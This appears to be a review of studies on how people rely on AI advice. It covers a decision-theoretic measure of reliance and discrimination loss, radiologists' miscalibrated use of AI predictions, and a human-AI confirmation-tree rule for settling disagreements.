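People who use an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too seldom. Yet researchers who look at individual decisions often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too often. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues (2024) resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

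Suppose a person and a model disagree about a hundred pictures. The model is right about 80% of the sixty sharp pictures but only 30% of the forty blurred ones.

| | Sharp pictures on which the model is followed | Blurred pictures on which the model is followed | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never following the model | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Always following the model | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The person's actual decisions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
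| Best choice of fifty pictures | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Best choice of any number | 60 | 0 | 76 |

Guo and colleagues call the better of the two fixed policies the rational baseline, here 60. The rational benchmark is the score of someone who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case, here 76. Between them is the score of someone who follows the model exactly as often as the person did, but in the best cases, here 70. They then calculate two losses as fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark:

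reliance loss = (76 − 70) / (76 − 60) = 0.375

discrimination loss = (70 − 50) / (76 − 60) = 1.25

The person gets six fewer answers right by following the model on fifty pictures instead of sixty, and another twenty fewer by following it on the wrong pictures. A researcher who wants to help should therefore teach this person to notice blur, because encouraging them to trust the model more would recover few of those answers.

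Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had given people an AI's advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test and found that explanations didn't improve their decisions. They suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than they should have, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

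In an experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering their answers. Such an experiment can't show whether people and an AI do better together. In the third experiment, on predicting rearrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

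These results may overstate discrimination loss. Nearly every case in such data is unique, so a benchmark fitted to the cases themselves can amount to knowing the answers in advance, which no real person could match. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that their conclusions still held with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together. The method also covers only choices between two answers, so it can't score someone who compromises between two numbers.

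### Radiologists and AI predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared experts' use of AI with the rules of probability. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, sometimes with an AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, and sometimes with both. For each abnormality, the radiologists gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In part of the experiment, they read the same patient's X-rays with and without the AI, waiting at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the first.

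Definitive tests don't exist for most of these conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18.3% closer to the AI's on average, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate overall. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI wasn't given, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4.0%.

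The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they were unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. People who combine evidence correctly would never do worse on average when given more of it.

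To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the reported probabilities:

reported log-odds = b × (log of the strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

Someone who follows the rules of probability has b and d equal to 1, and counts only the new evidence from the AI. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight, a mistake called automation neglect. The study found both automation neglect and a second mistake, signal dependence neglect, in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have already seen in the X-ray.

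Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI gives a prediction that is four times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If that evidence is all new to the radiologist, the odds should rise from 1/4 to 1, a probability of 50%. With a b of 0.5, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only 2 (the square root of 4) and reports 33%, which is too low. But if the AI is responding to a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, its prediction adds nothing and the answer should stay at 20%, so the same report of 33% is too high.

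Automation neglect alone could not have made the radiologists worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm must come from counting shared evidence twice. A low average weight on an AI's advice doesn't show that people should simply trust it more, because they may give it too little weight in some cases and too much in others. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment with AI recommendations.

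Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The radiologists had seen fifty examples of the AI's output during training, but this brief introduction evidently wasn't enough to teach them to combine the evidence correctly.

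### Combining independent judgements by a fixed rule

If people are poor at deciding when to follow an AI, an organisation can take that decision away from them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues (2026) test a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides.

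Berger and colleagues simulated the rule with over 41,000 recorded judgements from ten data sets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same cases without AI, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate than people with advice in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, because the two methods settled disagreements differently.

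| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person with AI advice is right in the end | Second person is right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers when it disagreed with them. They switched to correct advice 34% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. Out of every hundred cases, they ended up right on about 17.5 of the disagreements, compared with 21 for the tree.

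On these averages, though, taking the AI's answer in every disagreement would also have given 21. The tree's main advantage over the AI alone is therefore that a person has approved every decision, which matters where the law or the public expects human oversight. In some data sets, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree.

The second person was also right less often when the AI was wrong (47%) than when it was right (71%). If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the two rates would be the same. The difference suggests that people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI, so a second human opinion provides less protection than it seems to.

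The tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. People who received AI advice had no such help, so part of the tree's advantage may come from the extra labour. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts to be the second person, and their results support this. Compared with receiving AI advice, low performers did 17 points better when a high performer settled their disagreements with the AI, but about one point worse when another low performer did.

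They also compared the tree with AI advice that came with explanations. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equal in two. It was less accurate in three, all on Lai and Tan's fake hotel reviews, which people could spot only 51% of the time without help.
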